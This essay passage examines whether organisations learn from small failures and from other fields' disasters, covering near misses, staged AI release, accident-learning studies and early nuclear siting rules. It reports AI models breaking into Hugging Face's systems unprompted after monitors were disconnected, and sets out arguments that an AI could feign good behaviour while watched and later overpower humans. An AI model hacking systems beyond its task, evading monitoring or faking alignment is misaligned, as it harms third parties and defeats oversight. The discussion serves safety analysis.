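Researchers could test whether disasters share causes separately from whether lessons travel. They could collect records from pairs of similar organisations, only one of which later had a major accident, and remove everything written after the accident. Reviewers who knew disasters only from other fields would then try to identify the organisation in each pair that failed. If they did no better than chance, the supposed common causes would be largely hindsight.

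To test whether lessons travel, researchers could repeat the Überlingen workshops, randomly assigning teams to discuss a disaster from another field, discuss one from their own, or carry on as usual. A year later, inspectors who did not know the teams' assignments would count the useful changes each team had made to equipment, procedures and staffing. If lessons travel well, teams that discussed another field's disaster should have made clearly more of these changes than teams that discussed none, and nearly as many as teams that discussed one from their own field.

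## The case for learning from small failures of one's own

A field that struggles to learn from other people's disasters still has failures of its own, most of them small. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people learn to be safe mainly from such failures, and that trying to prevent all of them in advance makes the world more dangerous. He defended this position four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in a letter to the magazine *American Scientist* titled *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979). He developed it in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*.

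### Trial and error

Wildavsky believed that critics of nuclear power wanted to replace trial and error with "trial without error", which allows people to try a new technology only after someone has shown that it will do no harm. He thought nobody could meet that standard, because the harms that might happen are endless compared with those that have happened, and anyone trying to prove safety has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

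Precaution also uses up resources that people may need when something unexpected goes wrong. Wildavsky expected heavy precaution to favour large organisations with uniform methods, because small ones could not afford it. Everyone would then respond to a surprise in the same way, probably late and perhaps wrongly. Wildavsky and Wildavsky add in *Risk and Safety* that wealth protects health. They cite an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income lowers a 45-year-old factory worker's risk about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace.

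People learn from their errors. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and engineers remove the faults as they gain experience. If people run fewer trials, they have fewer mistakes to learn from, and more faults remain.

Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation, which means preventing harm, and resilience, which means recovering from harm and learning from it. To anticipate well, people must know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience takes general resources such as knowledge, money and organisation, but much less foresight.

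Wildavsky wanted a balance of anticipation and resilience, with more weight on resilience. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), he preferred anticipation only where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. In the 1979 letter, he was willing to guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms, and he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry.

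That concern about dominance follows from what Wildavsky called the "rule of sacrifice": a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. When one restaurant closes after a bad idea, other owners learn from it and the city still has restaurants. Short counters that this works only if the parts fail separately, because in a tightly connected system one failure can disable the backups too. Some damage may also be irreversible, and the people who suffer from an error are often not the ones who gain from the trial. Even a sympathetic reviewer of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman (1988), pointed out that people in relatively poor Utah live much longer than people in wealthier Nevada, so more wealth does not always bring more safety.

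Another gap in the argument is that an industry can make small errors without learning from them, as happened before the accident at Three Mile Island. Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, explains that similar incidents at other plants, and repeated trouble with the same equipment at Three Mile Island, had already provided information that could have prevented the accident. By 2004 a typical nuclear plant was recording more than 2,000 problems a year, nine in ten of which it would have ignored a decade earlier.

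### Learning from what almost happened

Trial and error works poorly when serious errors are rare, as accidents are in commercial aviation. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) states that "learning only from rare events means that learning only occurs rarely".

In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) describe two ways around this. An organisation can learn more from each event by studying it in detail and from several points of view. It can also simulate experience by examining near misses and imagining how events could have gone differently.

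The second method has a statistical basis. The same conditions could have produced many different outcomes, and if only luck separates a near-collision from a collision, near-collisions are a larger sample of the same danger. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) gives figures from a month of surveillance at four American airports. No two aircraft collided on the taxiways, but at John F. Kennedy airport in New York, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision eight times in 148,883 interactions, or about once in 18,600. An airport can learn very little from a count of zero collisions, but it can track the rate of close calls and investigate all eight.

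March and colleagues do not promise that these methods produce valid knowledge. People in an organisation have to agree on what an event meant before they can act together, and they may agree on the wrong explanation. Even a correct explanation may not reach the people who can act on it. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how analysts at a confidential reporting system for American pilots noticed that skilled crews were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. The finding did not reach the right people at the Federal Aviation Administration, which took no corrective action until after several accidents.

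### Releasing AI in stages

AI developers also use a form of trial and error. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating program, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for deception and spam. It published larger versions over the following months, while watching for misuse, and released the full version that November.

The company later called this approach iterative deployment. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argued that laboratory tests cannot reveal every way people will use or abuse a system, so developers have to learn some of them from real use. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI revised its reasons for the approach. It had once pictured artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, arriving in a single moment, and so thought existing systems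 called for caution out of proportion to their power. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems and planned to learn from each how to make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at the company, objected that the cautious release of GPT-2 had already been iterative.

A developer can safely learn more this way if it can undo a release, for example by changing or withdrawing a model that runs on its own computers. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot recall it, so each stage of GPT-2's release was permanent and OpenAI could only decide whether to go on to the next.

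The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting those products, and they expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They think an AI system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before people let it make important ones. Much like Wildavsky, they favour resilience, and they warn that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

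They have since clarified the limits of this view in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect much faster change. Both groups agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and was deployed within the next decade, that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure, and that nobody had yet found a way to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

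### Near misses that reassure people

People can learn from small failures only if they recognise them as failures. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers often count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards.

In *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen describe one of their experiments, in which students, NASA staff and space contractors read about a fictional manager who skipped a review and took other shortcuts while supervising an unmanned spacecraft. Each participant read one of three endings: the mission succeeded, a design fault ruined it, or the same fault appeared but the craft could still send data because it happened to be at the right angle to the sun. Participants judged the manager about as favorably after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, although the manager's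 decisions were the same in all three cases.

Dillon and Tinsley also had students operate a simulated Mars rover day by day for payoffs, and gave them estimates of the possible damage to its wheels. All the students saw the same data on past failures, but those who also read a paragraph about near misses made riskier choices. The researchers distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and argue that near misses lower the felt risk.

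A harmless outcome justifies a little reassurance. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that foam strikes never destroy a space shuttle and that they destroy one in every hundred shuttles hit. After ten strikes without a loss, the manager should lower the probability that strikes are dangerous only from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent, because ten safe flights are likely either way. NASA's managers drew much more comfort than that from earlier strikes. They would have learned more by examining where the foam had hit, and how hard, than they did from the safe landings.

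How people respond to a near miss can depend on how they see it. In a study of hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to protect themselves (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

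People do not always relax after a false alarm, either. In *Close encounters*, Dillon cites research on Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 and hit North Carolina instead. The researchers found no sign that the false alarm made people take the next hurricane, Fran, less seriously.

Airlines offer evidence from outside the laboratory. According to 50SkyShades' *US airlines learning from accident close calls*, a study by Madsen and others found that airlines learn from a near miss if it belongs to a recognised category that they know has caused accidents before. They may fail to use the information in other near misses.

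This finding is a problem for any field that hopes to learn only from its own experience. Before its first major accident, a field hasn't learned from experience which kinds of event are deadly, so its near misses are the kind that airlines tend to overlook. Disasters in other fields could help it identify some of these events by showing how much harm a danger revealed by its own near misses might do.

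The AI field has already had a dispute of this kind. In July 2026, after earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, OpenAI models working on an exam broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, by Scott Alexander, criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for finding the limited harm reassuring. Alexander compares this to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. The incident showed that an AI system could break into another company without anyone asking it to, but one mild case is weak evidence of how bad later ones might be. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took it as a warning, saying that the company had paused training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

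### No second attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accept that people usually learn from failure, but object that nobody will survive the failure that matters most.

Engineers make an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and they do not understand what most of those numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to produce systems whose goals differ from the ones their developers intended. They argue that a system that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well while people could still switch it off, so its good behaviour would not show that its goals were safe. If it later became capable enough to overpower humanity, it would no longer have that reason. The developers' methods would therefore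 have to work on the first system with that capability, after being tested only on systems without it.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw on three kinds of engineering to show how hard this is. Engineers can test a space probe on the ground but cannot repair it after launch. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer in August 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit, and could not send anyone to inspect it. Operators can control a nuclear reactor because a small share of the neutrons, less than one in a hundred, appear after a delay. If the chain reaction can grow without those neutrons, it grows too fast for people to respond, as it did at Chernobyl. In computer security, an attacker searches for an unusual case the designers overlooked, and a hostile AI could do the same to its safeguards. Engineers understood rockets and reactors far better than anyone understands the inside of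 a large AI model, and they still had disasters.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had answered an earlier version of the argument. He agreed that developers must succeed on the first attempt that could be fatal, but argued that they can learn useful things beforehand, for example by studying deception in weaker models and finding out which methods detect it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that weaker models lack the one thing that matters, a real chance of winning. That makes the tests weaker evidence, but they are still useful, just as ground tests of a probe find faults despite being incomplete.

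Narayanan and Kapoor argue that great intelligence would not by itself bring great power, because power also depends on what people connect a system to. They expect people to grant access slowly, as systems prove reliable. The Hugging Face incident weakens this argument. One of the models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to a company statement quoted by Astral Codex Ten. Slow adoption by customers gives little protection if a model can reach other companies' computers during a test.

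Alexander takes a position between the two sides. He expects AI to cause visible problems before it becomes superintelligent (far more capable than any human), and he expects people to pay attention to them. These problems would give people "a few extra chances along the way". But he thinks a real superintelligence would understand how people react to warnings and try not to give any.

Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice lets parts fail so that the whole can survive, but the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would destroy the whole. Someone who accepted their account could oppose building such a system on Wildavsky's own terms. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether their account is right.

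### Which small failures are useful

Small failures can protect a field only if they come before the large one. Near-collisions come before most collisions because aircraft cross paths constantly and usually miss. AI may follow the same pattern if its abilities grow gradually, since a system might try something dangerous while still too weak to succeed. Developers would have no such failure to learn from if the system waited until it was strong enough, or if it improved too quickly for them to study the weaker versions.

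The small failures also have to resemble the large one. The declining injury rate at Texas City was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion because falls and cuts have different causes from explosions. Wrong answers and offensive text may likewise be poor evidence of whether an AI system would deceive its developers. Attempts to evade monitoring are probably much closer to the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

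Finally, people have to read the failures correctly and pass them to someone who can act. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid had been eating into the reactor's lid for years before workers found the damage in 2002. The experiments on near misses suggest that people often find them too reassuring, though a clear account of how the disaster almost happened can help. Counting near-collisions doesn't change how far apart aircraft fly, but an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested and might behave well because someone is watching.

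## Do organisations learn from accidents that happen to others?

In several industries, including freight railroads and banking, researchers have measured whether firms become safer after other firms' accidents. They have mostly found that firms learn from one another, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. But nearly all of it concerns firms in the same field as the one that had the accident, and hardly anyone has measured whether an accident in one field makes another field safer.

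### The usual method

The method began in factories and shipyards, where costs fell as workers built more aircraft or ships. Researchers apply the same idea to accidents by relating a firm's accident rate to the accidents that it and other firms have already had. A typical equation, using natural logarithms (ln), is:

ln(accident rate) = a + b × ln(own past accidents) + c × ln(others' past accidents) + controls

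The accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the amount of work, such as millions of train miles. Past accidents are running totals up to the previous year, and the controls are other factors that affect risk, such as new technology. Researchers use regression, a statistical method, to find the values of a, b and c that best fit the records. If c is negative, firms tended to have lower accident rates after other firms had had more accidents.

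Suppose, as an invented example, that c is -0.1. A railroad has 10 accidents per million train miles, and the other railroads have had 200 accidents between them. Each doubling of that total multiplies the railroad's rate by 2 to the power of -0.1, or about 0.93, a cut of about 7 per cent. The rate would fall to about 9.3 when the total reached 400, and to 8.7 when it reached 800. Halving the rate would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many accidents.

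If b and c are equal, a firm gains as much from a doubling of others' accidents as from a doubling of its own, but it can still learn more from each accident of its own. Suppose b is also -0.1 and the railroad has had 20 accidents of its own. One more of its own would go with a fall of about 0.5 per cent in its rate, while one more elsewhere would go with a fall of only 0.05 per cent, a tenth as much.

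### Railroads, rockets and banks

In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) studied American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 and distinguished four ways to learn from accidents. A railroad can analyse its own accidents or copy what other railroads did after theirs. It can also adopt recommendations that an outside agency makes after investigating a particular accident, or follow rules that regulators write after studying accidents across the industry.

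The railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own, but mainly through outside agencies' recommendations and regulation. This suggests that they would have learned much less by only watching one another.

Recommendations also help only if somebody acts on them. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) investigated American rail safety for the Howard Center, looking at reforms that accident investigators had recommended repeatedly, some for decades. They found a cycle in which the industry objected, the federal regulator did not act, Congress gave way and another accident followed.

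Baum and Dahlin's *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007) used accident costs to study the largest freight railroads over the same years. Railroads learned more from their own experience when their accident rate was close to the level they aimed for, and more from other railroads' experience when it was further from that level. A firm that is satisfied with its record may therefore be the least likely to learn from others, which is discouraging for a field that has not yet had a major accident.

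The space launch industry is convenient for studying failure because its failures are hard to hide (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) related the chance that a launch would fail to running totals of earlier successes and failures. They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and more from large failures than from small ones.

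Kim and Miner (2007) studied American commercial banks, using ratings of the banks' condition to identify those that had nearly failed. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a review by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), reports that near failures had more effect on learning than actual failures did. People at a bank that recovers can still explain what went wrong and how it got out of trouble, whereas a bank that fails disappears and people forget it.

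Denrell argues in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that managers can easily form false beliefs about what works because they mostly see organisations that survived. If the firms that took a certain risk either did very well or went bankrupt, someone who looks only at the survivors will think the risk is a good idea.

### Heart surgeons

In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts from October 1999 to September 2009 as they learned a new kind of bypass operation, done on a beating heart instead of a stopped one. The researchers analysed 6,516 operations and counted one as a failure if the patient died in hospital, as about 3 per cent did. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, the surgeon, the hospital and the date.

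A surgeon's next patient had about 19 per cent higher odds of dying for each earlier death among the surgeon's own patients, and about 3.5 per cent lower odds for each earlier death among the patients of colleagues at the same hospital. For a patient with a 3.5 per cent risk of dying, one more death among colleagues' patients would reduce the risk to about 3.4 per cent. Colleagues' successes had no clear effect.

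KC and colleagues explain this with attribution theory, the study of how people explain events. People tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or a difficult case, and other people's failures on what those people did. A surgeon who thinks a colleague made a mistake has a reason to find out what it was. The researchers had data only on who operated and who died, so they could not test this explanation directly or tell which deaths a surgeon knew about.

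The study is less encouraging about learning between hospitals. Deaths at other hospitals had no significant effect, even though the surgeons there were doing the same operation in the same state. Surgeons may not have heard about those deaths, or may have dismissed them as someone else's problem.

Surgeons also seem to have benefited more from colleagues' failures when they had more failures of their own. KC et al. estimated that deaths among colleagues' patients had almost no effect on a surgeon who had never lost a patient, and that the effect became more favourable with each death among the surgeon's own patients. This seems to fit the view that fields need their own accidents, although findings about individual surgeons may not apply to industries. The estimate for surgeons without a death is also imprecise, and even the overall effect of deaths among colleagues' patients was not statistically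 significant at the 5 per cent level.

### Finding learning where there is none

A more general reason for caution is that regressions of this kind can show learning where there was none. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of what had happened before, so no learning was possible. Yet a common form of the regression, which includes running totals of both successes and failures, implied that each past failure cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, more than the entire risk.

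They found two causes. The first is that the total of failures stays the same between one failure and the next while the total of successes climbs, and the sequence always ends in a failure. This makes successes appear to raise the chance of failure and past failures appear to lower it. The second is that running totals drift over time, which makes the usual tests of significance unreliable. In the random data, results looked significant nearly half the time instead of the expected 5 per cent.

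Bennett and Snyder then turned to American liver transplants. In the common regression, transplant centres appeared to learn from patients who died within a day, but the apparent effect was only about half as large as the one from random data. They also tried a safer method, which uses recent failures instead of running totals. Across more than 111,000 transplants, when a patient died within a day, the risk of another such death at the centre's next transplant was about 0.7 percentage points higher than the normal risk of just over 1 per cent. They found little evidence that the centres were learning.

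They did not rerun the earlier studies, and they caution that learning may still be taking place. The problem is probably most serious for the launch study, because the flawed method tends to produce the same pattern, "failures teach more than successes". The flaw does not explain the surgeons' results well, since their own failures were associated with worse results and their own successes with better ones. The first problem also should not affect totals of other people's failures, because the death of a surgeon's own patient adds nothing to the colleagues' total. Those totals can still drift, so the second problem remains.

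Dahlin and colleagues also point out that many studies leave out regulators, insurers, trade unions and the press, all of which may push firms to change after an accident. Firms then get credit for learning that was organised by others. Dahlin and Baum's study of railroads is useful partly because it includes these outside influences.

### Forgetting

Researchers can measure forgetting by giving older accidents less weight in the running total and finding the rate of decay that best fits the records. In another invented example, an accident loses 20 per cent of its remaining weight each year, so it counts for about half as much after three years and about a tenth as much after ten.

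In the launch industry, Madsen and Desai found that knowledge from failures faded, but more slowly than knowledge from successes. According to The Space Review, the industry lost an American Delta rocket to a wiring fault in 1986. Afterwards, teams inspected the wiring on existing boosters and tested how chafing damaged different kinds of insulation. The industry developed new procedures and tools to protect the wires. Twelve years later, it lost another rocket to the same kind of fault.

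Organisations forget partly because managers' attention moves on. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) found that drug companies worked to prevent further product recalls after a recent one, but that profits and other goals gradually took over. Dahlin and colleagues therefore think that lessons are safest when firms build them into equipment, such as better brakes, or into routine work, where they no longer depend on anyone remembering the accident.

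In *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, Liu and Triantis built a computer simulation of how firms learn from serious errors and then forget. In their model, a serious error raises a firm's attention to safety, which then fades, and the firm's knowledge rises and falls with its attention. Firms that took safety seriously had fewer errors, and so learned less from failure. The simulation uses no new data, so it only shows what follows from its assumptions, but it suggests that a careful firm may need to learn from others' accidents more than a careless one does.

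The evidence on forgetting also comes mainly from accidents within a firm's own industry. Lessons from another field may well fade faster, because they start with less emotional impact and less outside pressure to act on them.

### Opportunity, motivation and ability

Dahlin and colleagues sort the influences on learning into three requirements. Opportunity means having information about failures and enough time to study it. Motivation is the willingness to spend effort and money to prevent another failure. Ability is the skill to work out the causes and make changes that help.

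The opportunity to learn about failures helps to explain the results for banks and surgeons. A bank that had nearly failed was still in business, so its competitors could study it, and surgeons were more likely to know about deaths in their own hospital than in others. The cause of an accident matters too. Airlines learned from other airlines' accidents as well as their own, and learned more when the causes were complicated, perhaps because a complicated accident is harder to blame on one pilot.

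Railroads looked beyond their own experience when their accident rates were far from their targets, which fits the idea that learning from others depends on motivation. A study of Japanese nuclear companies by Mitsuhashi (2012) shows how experience can weaken that motivation. The companies did not learn from harmless errors at other firms if they had already had similar ones themselves. They may have taken each new report as further evidence that such errors were safe.

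Ability is harder to measure, and researchers have often inferred it from differences they could not otherwise explain. *Learning to learn from failures* (Desai, 2016) is an exception, and found strong support for the idea that a railroad's operating experience affects how it learns from failure. Surgeons who had performed more successful operations also learned more from their own failures. Learning from other people's accidents may therefore be harder for a new field, because it has less experience of its own.

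In the Copenhagen Business School interview *Learning from failure is harder than we think*, Dahlin, a professor there, says that the three requirements multiply together, so that "if one of them is zero, learning is zero". To take another invented example, suppose a company scores 0.9 for opportunity, 0.1 for motivation and 0.5 for ability, which gives 0.045. Perfect information would raise opportunity to 1 and the result only to 0.05, but raising motivation to 0.5 instead would bring the result to 0.225. If this is right, publishing more accident reports will do little for a field with little motivation to change. The 2018 review, however, left open how the three requirements work together.

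### Accidents in other fields

None of the four main studies shows an organisation learning from an accident in a different field. Railroads learned from other railroads, banks from other banks, and surgeons only from colleagues in the same building. Even if banks also learned from failed savings institutions, that would be learning between similar businesses, since both take deposits and make loans. The studies therefore provide fairly good evidence that organisations learn from accidents in their own sector, but almost none on whether they learn from accidents in other sectors.

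Lessons may be harder to transfer between sectors. Dahlin and colleagues point out that errors and bad outcomes are more closely linked in some fields than in others. Airline crews make an error at least every four minutes, according to one analysis they cite, but very few of these errors lead to an accident. In a hospital, a patient may die after an operation that everyone performed correctly. A method that works where failures usually have a clear cause may work less well where staff expect some deaths whatever they do.

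The clearest example of transfer between industries in their review is the checklist, which hospitals took from aviation. A 2014 review of checklist studies found either improvements or no effect, and some of the disappointing cases involved surgeons who resisted using checklists. In any case, the hospitals were copying a successful practice rather than learning from a particular air crash, and they already had many deaths of their own.

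Researchers would need records from several industries over a few decades to settle whether organisations learn from accidents in other sectors. For each firm, they would need the dates and causes of its accidents and near misses, how much work it did and what safety changes it made. They would also need to know whether a recommendation or law prompted each change, so that they could tell whether the firm had acted on its own.

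The hardest problem in measuring this kind of learning is that everyone hears about a famous disaster at the same time. If all pipeline companies became safer after a refinery explosion, it would be difficult to tell whether they had learned from it or had benefited from better equipment or a stronger economy. Researchers could compare pipeline companies that have a link to a refinery, such as a shared insurer or director, with those that have none.

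Suppose that faulty level gauges contributed to the explosion, and that two years later the connected companies have cut gauge faults by 20 per cent and the others by 5 per cent. If corrosion faults have fallen by 5 per cent in both groups, the connected companies probably learned something about gauges from the refinery. If the connected companies' corrosion faults have also fallen by 20 per cent, they were probably just improving faster in general.

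The records would also have to include fields that had never had a major accident. With few serious accidents to count there, researchers would have to rely on near misses, inspections and changes to equipment or procedures. They could then see whether outside disasters changed practice in these fields as much as in fields with disasters of their own. If only the fields with their own disasters responded, much as deaths among colleagues' patients seem to have helped only surgeons who had lost patients themselves, that would be strong evidence that fields learn from others only after an accident of their own.

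## Safety reforms made before a field's first major accident

Accident statistics are of little use for studying fields that have not yet had a major accident, so the best evidence comes from the history of particular reforms. American nuclear engineers, the biologists who invented genetic engineering and the makers of carbon nanotubes all took precautions early. The American chemical industry after Bhopal and Sweden's nuclear operators after Three Mile Island are useful comparisons because they were responding to accidents abroad but in their own industries. Only the nanotube case comes close to passing all four tests for learning before a field's own disaster.

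### Reactors and the square-root rule

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed American reactors and, from 1954, licensed private ones. In June 1947, when the government still owned every American reactor, the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes the committee's method. It asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and design equipment to prevent it. Members then tried to think of a worse accident, and if they thought of a plausible one, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate.

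Teller explained that a mistake in building a car might kill up to ten people and a mistake in an aeroplane 150, but a mistake in a reactor could endanger a whole city. Therefore "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic". This closely resembles the "trial without error" that Wildavsky attacked three decades later. The first engineer on the committee objected at the time because he thought safeguards should come from experience, not theory. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties.

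The committee was influential. In 1948 it considered a 30,000-kilowatt research reactor that the AEC might have built at Argonne National Laboratory's site near Chicago. A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive fragments of split atoms (fission products) continue to decay. *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper by McCullough, Mills and Teller for a 1955 conference in Geneva, gives a formula that puts this heat at about 7 per cent of normal power one second after shutdown. For the Argonne design that is 2,100 kilowatts, and more than 200 kilowatts would remain a day later. If the cooling water drained away, the fuel could melt and release as much as nine million curies of radioactive gas.

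The Reactor Safeguard Committee decided that the reactor would be unsafe at its originally proposed site, according to the *Supplementary Report to Reactor Safeguard Committee*, which the project's steering committee issued in about 1950. In 1948, after this decision, the Atomic Energy Commission decided to open a remote testing station, and it built the reactor there, about 45 miles west of Idaho Falls. The designers also added equipment to keep the fuel under water.

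For reactors in general the committee had a rule of thumb for the distance within which nobody should live. Writers usually date it to a committee report of 1950, though Mazuzan and Walker say that the committee had the formula by 1948:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The committee assumed that half the fission products would escape in a cloud, with no building to contain them, and allowed for the weather and the time needed for evacuation. A person at the boundary might still receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose.

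Under the rule, the radius of the empty area around a reactor, in miles, was one hundredth of the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, so the area grew in direct proportion to power. A reactor of 10,000 kilowatts needed a radius of one mile. A large modern reactor, which produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat and turns it into roughly 1,000 megawatts of electricity, would need a radius of 17.3 miles. That circle would cover some 940 square miles, about three times the land area of New York City.

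Electricity companies could not work with the old rule on distance, because they wanted their plants near their customers to save money on transmission lines. General Electric's engineers found a way around this at West Milton, New York, which was only 25 to 30 miles from Albany and two other cities. They enclosed a submarine reactor there in a large steel shell. Nearly all later American power reactors had some kind of containment building, and distance mattered less and less. *Protective Actions as a Factor in Power Reactor Siting* (Gant and Schweitzer, 1984) reported that the edge of a plant's exclusion area was by then 0.1 to 0.6 miles away. The average was about 0.4 miles, roughly a fortieth of what the old rule would have required for a large plant.

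### Where the nuclear engineers got their ideas

None of this followed a serious reactor accident in the United States. McCullough and his co-authors wrote in 1955 that there had essentially been none anywhere, and they attributed this partly to luck. A Canadian research reactor had been badly damaged in 1952, but nobody died. McCullough and his co-authors wanted enough caution to protect the public and to ensure that no catastrophe would delay the development of reactors.

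It is harder to say whether McCullough and colleagues were learning from disasters elsewhere. They compared running a reactor to making explosives and virulent poison under the same roof. Their committee included people from an explosives company, several chemical companies, an insurer and the Weather Bureau, who presumably brought their industries' habits with them. But they name no explosion or poisoning in the paper as their model. Although they were working from theory, they knew what radiation could do to people, since the United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

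There is much better evidence of borrowing for the pressure vessel that holds a reactor's core, which has much in common with a steam boiler. Boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century, and American cities and states responded with a confusing variety of laws. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers formed a committee to write a common standard, which the society adopted in 1915. It set up a special committee on reactor vessels in 1955, and by 1963 the code had a section on them. In the meantime, the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields, told Congress that the agency wanted standards for other atomic equipment "somewhat analogous" to the pressure-vessel codes.

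Boiler explosions helped make reactors safer before nuclear power had its own disaster, through a code that engineers had been revising for forty years. A reactor designer could follow the code without ever reading about an exploding boiler. This avoids much of the difficulty of applying the lessons of one field's accident to another field, but it works only where the two fields share a component. Mazuzan and Walker stress that the AEC had no comparable body of engineering knowledge when it had to decide where reactors could be built.

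The committee's successor, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, remained wary of expressing that judgement in numbers. In a letter to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), it warned that putting figures in a federal regulation might make companies less alert to problems at a site once the AEC had approved it (ACRS, 1960). The AEC nevertheless adopted siting criteria in 1962.

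### An estimate nobody could complete

Congress wanted to know how bad a reactor accident could be because it was considering a law on insurance for nuclear plants. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 study *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, known as WASH-740, assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. In its worst case, the cooling, emergency cooling and containment all failed, causing up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

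The study gave only a rough estimate of how likely such an accident was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) explains that the AEC polled experts, suggested odds of about one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Reactors had grown by the time the study was updated in the mid-1960s, and *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new worst case as 45,000 deaths. A contractor used the limited operating record to estimate that a major accident would happen at most once in every 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another method gave odds so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC did not publish the update.

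WASH-740 did less for safety than the committee's cruder method. When a committee member thought of a particular accident, engineers could respond by adding a pump or a steel shell, but it was much harder to decide what to do about an estimate of 3,400 deaths with an unknown probability.

### Too cautious, or not cautious enough?

Many people in the nuclear industry thought the precautions excessive. Teller's friends called his group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". In 1955 Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, feared that unnecessary regulation would kill a great benefit to mankind at birth. A member of the later safeguards committee wondered aloud about "overprotection in this industry". Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of risk, complained in 1969 that experts' excessive caution had produced a generation of "nuclear hypochondriacs". He calculated that nuclear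 power was safer than almost any other technology.

Later events mostly support the cautious side. According to Wellock, reviewers realised in 1966 that the core of one of the new, larger reactors might melt through its vessel and break the containment. Companies had been building reactors closer to cities for a decade on the understanding that the containment would hold. When about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building did keep nearly all the radioactive material inside, and the authorities only advised pregnant women and young children to leave. The Chernobyl reactor had no comparable building.

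The critics were still right that the first rule, the 17-mile radius, was too blunt. If the AEC had insisted on it, there would have been very few places to put a large reactor, and containment provided much of the same protection at a price companies would pay. But the critics had less reason to think that the industry could safely have done without any rule until something went wrong.

### Biologists stop their own experiments

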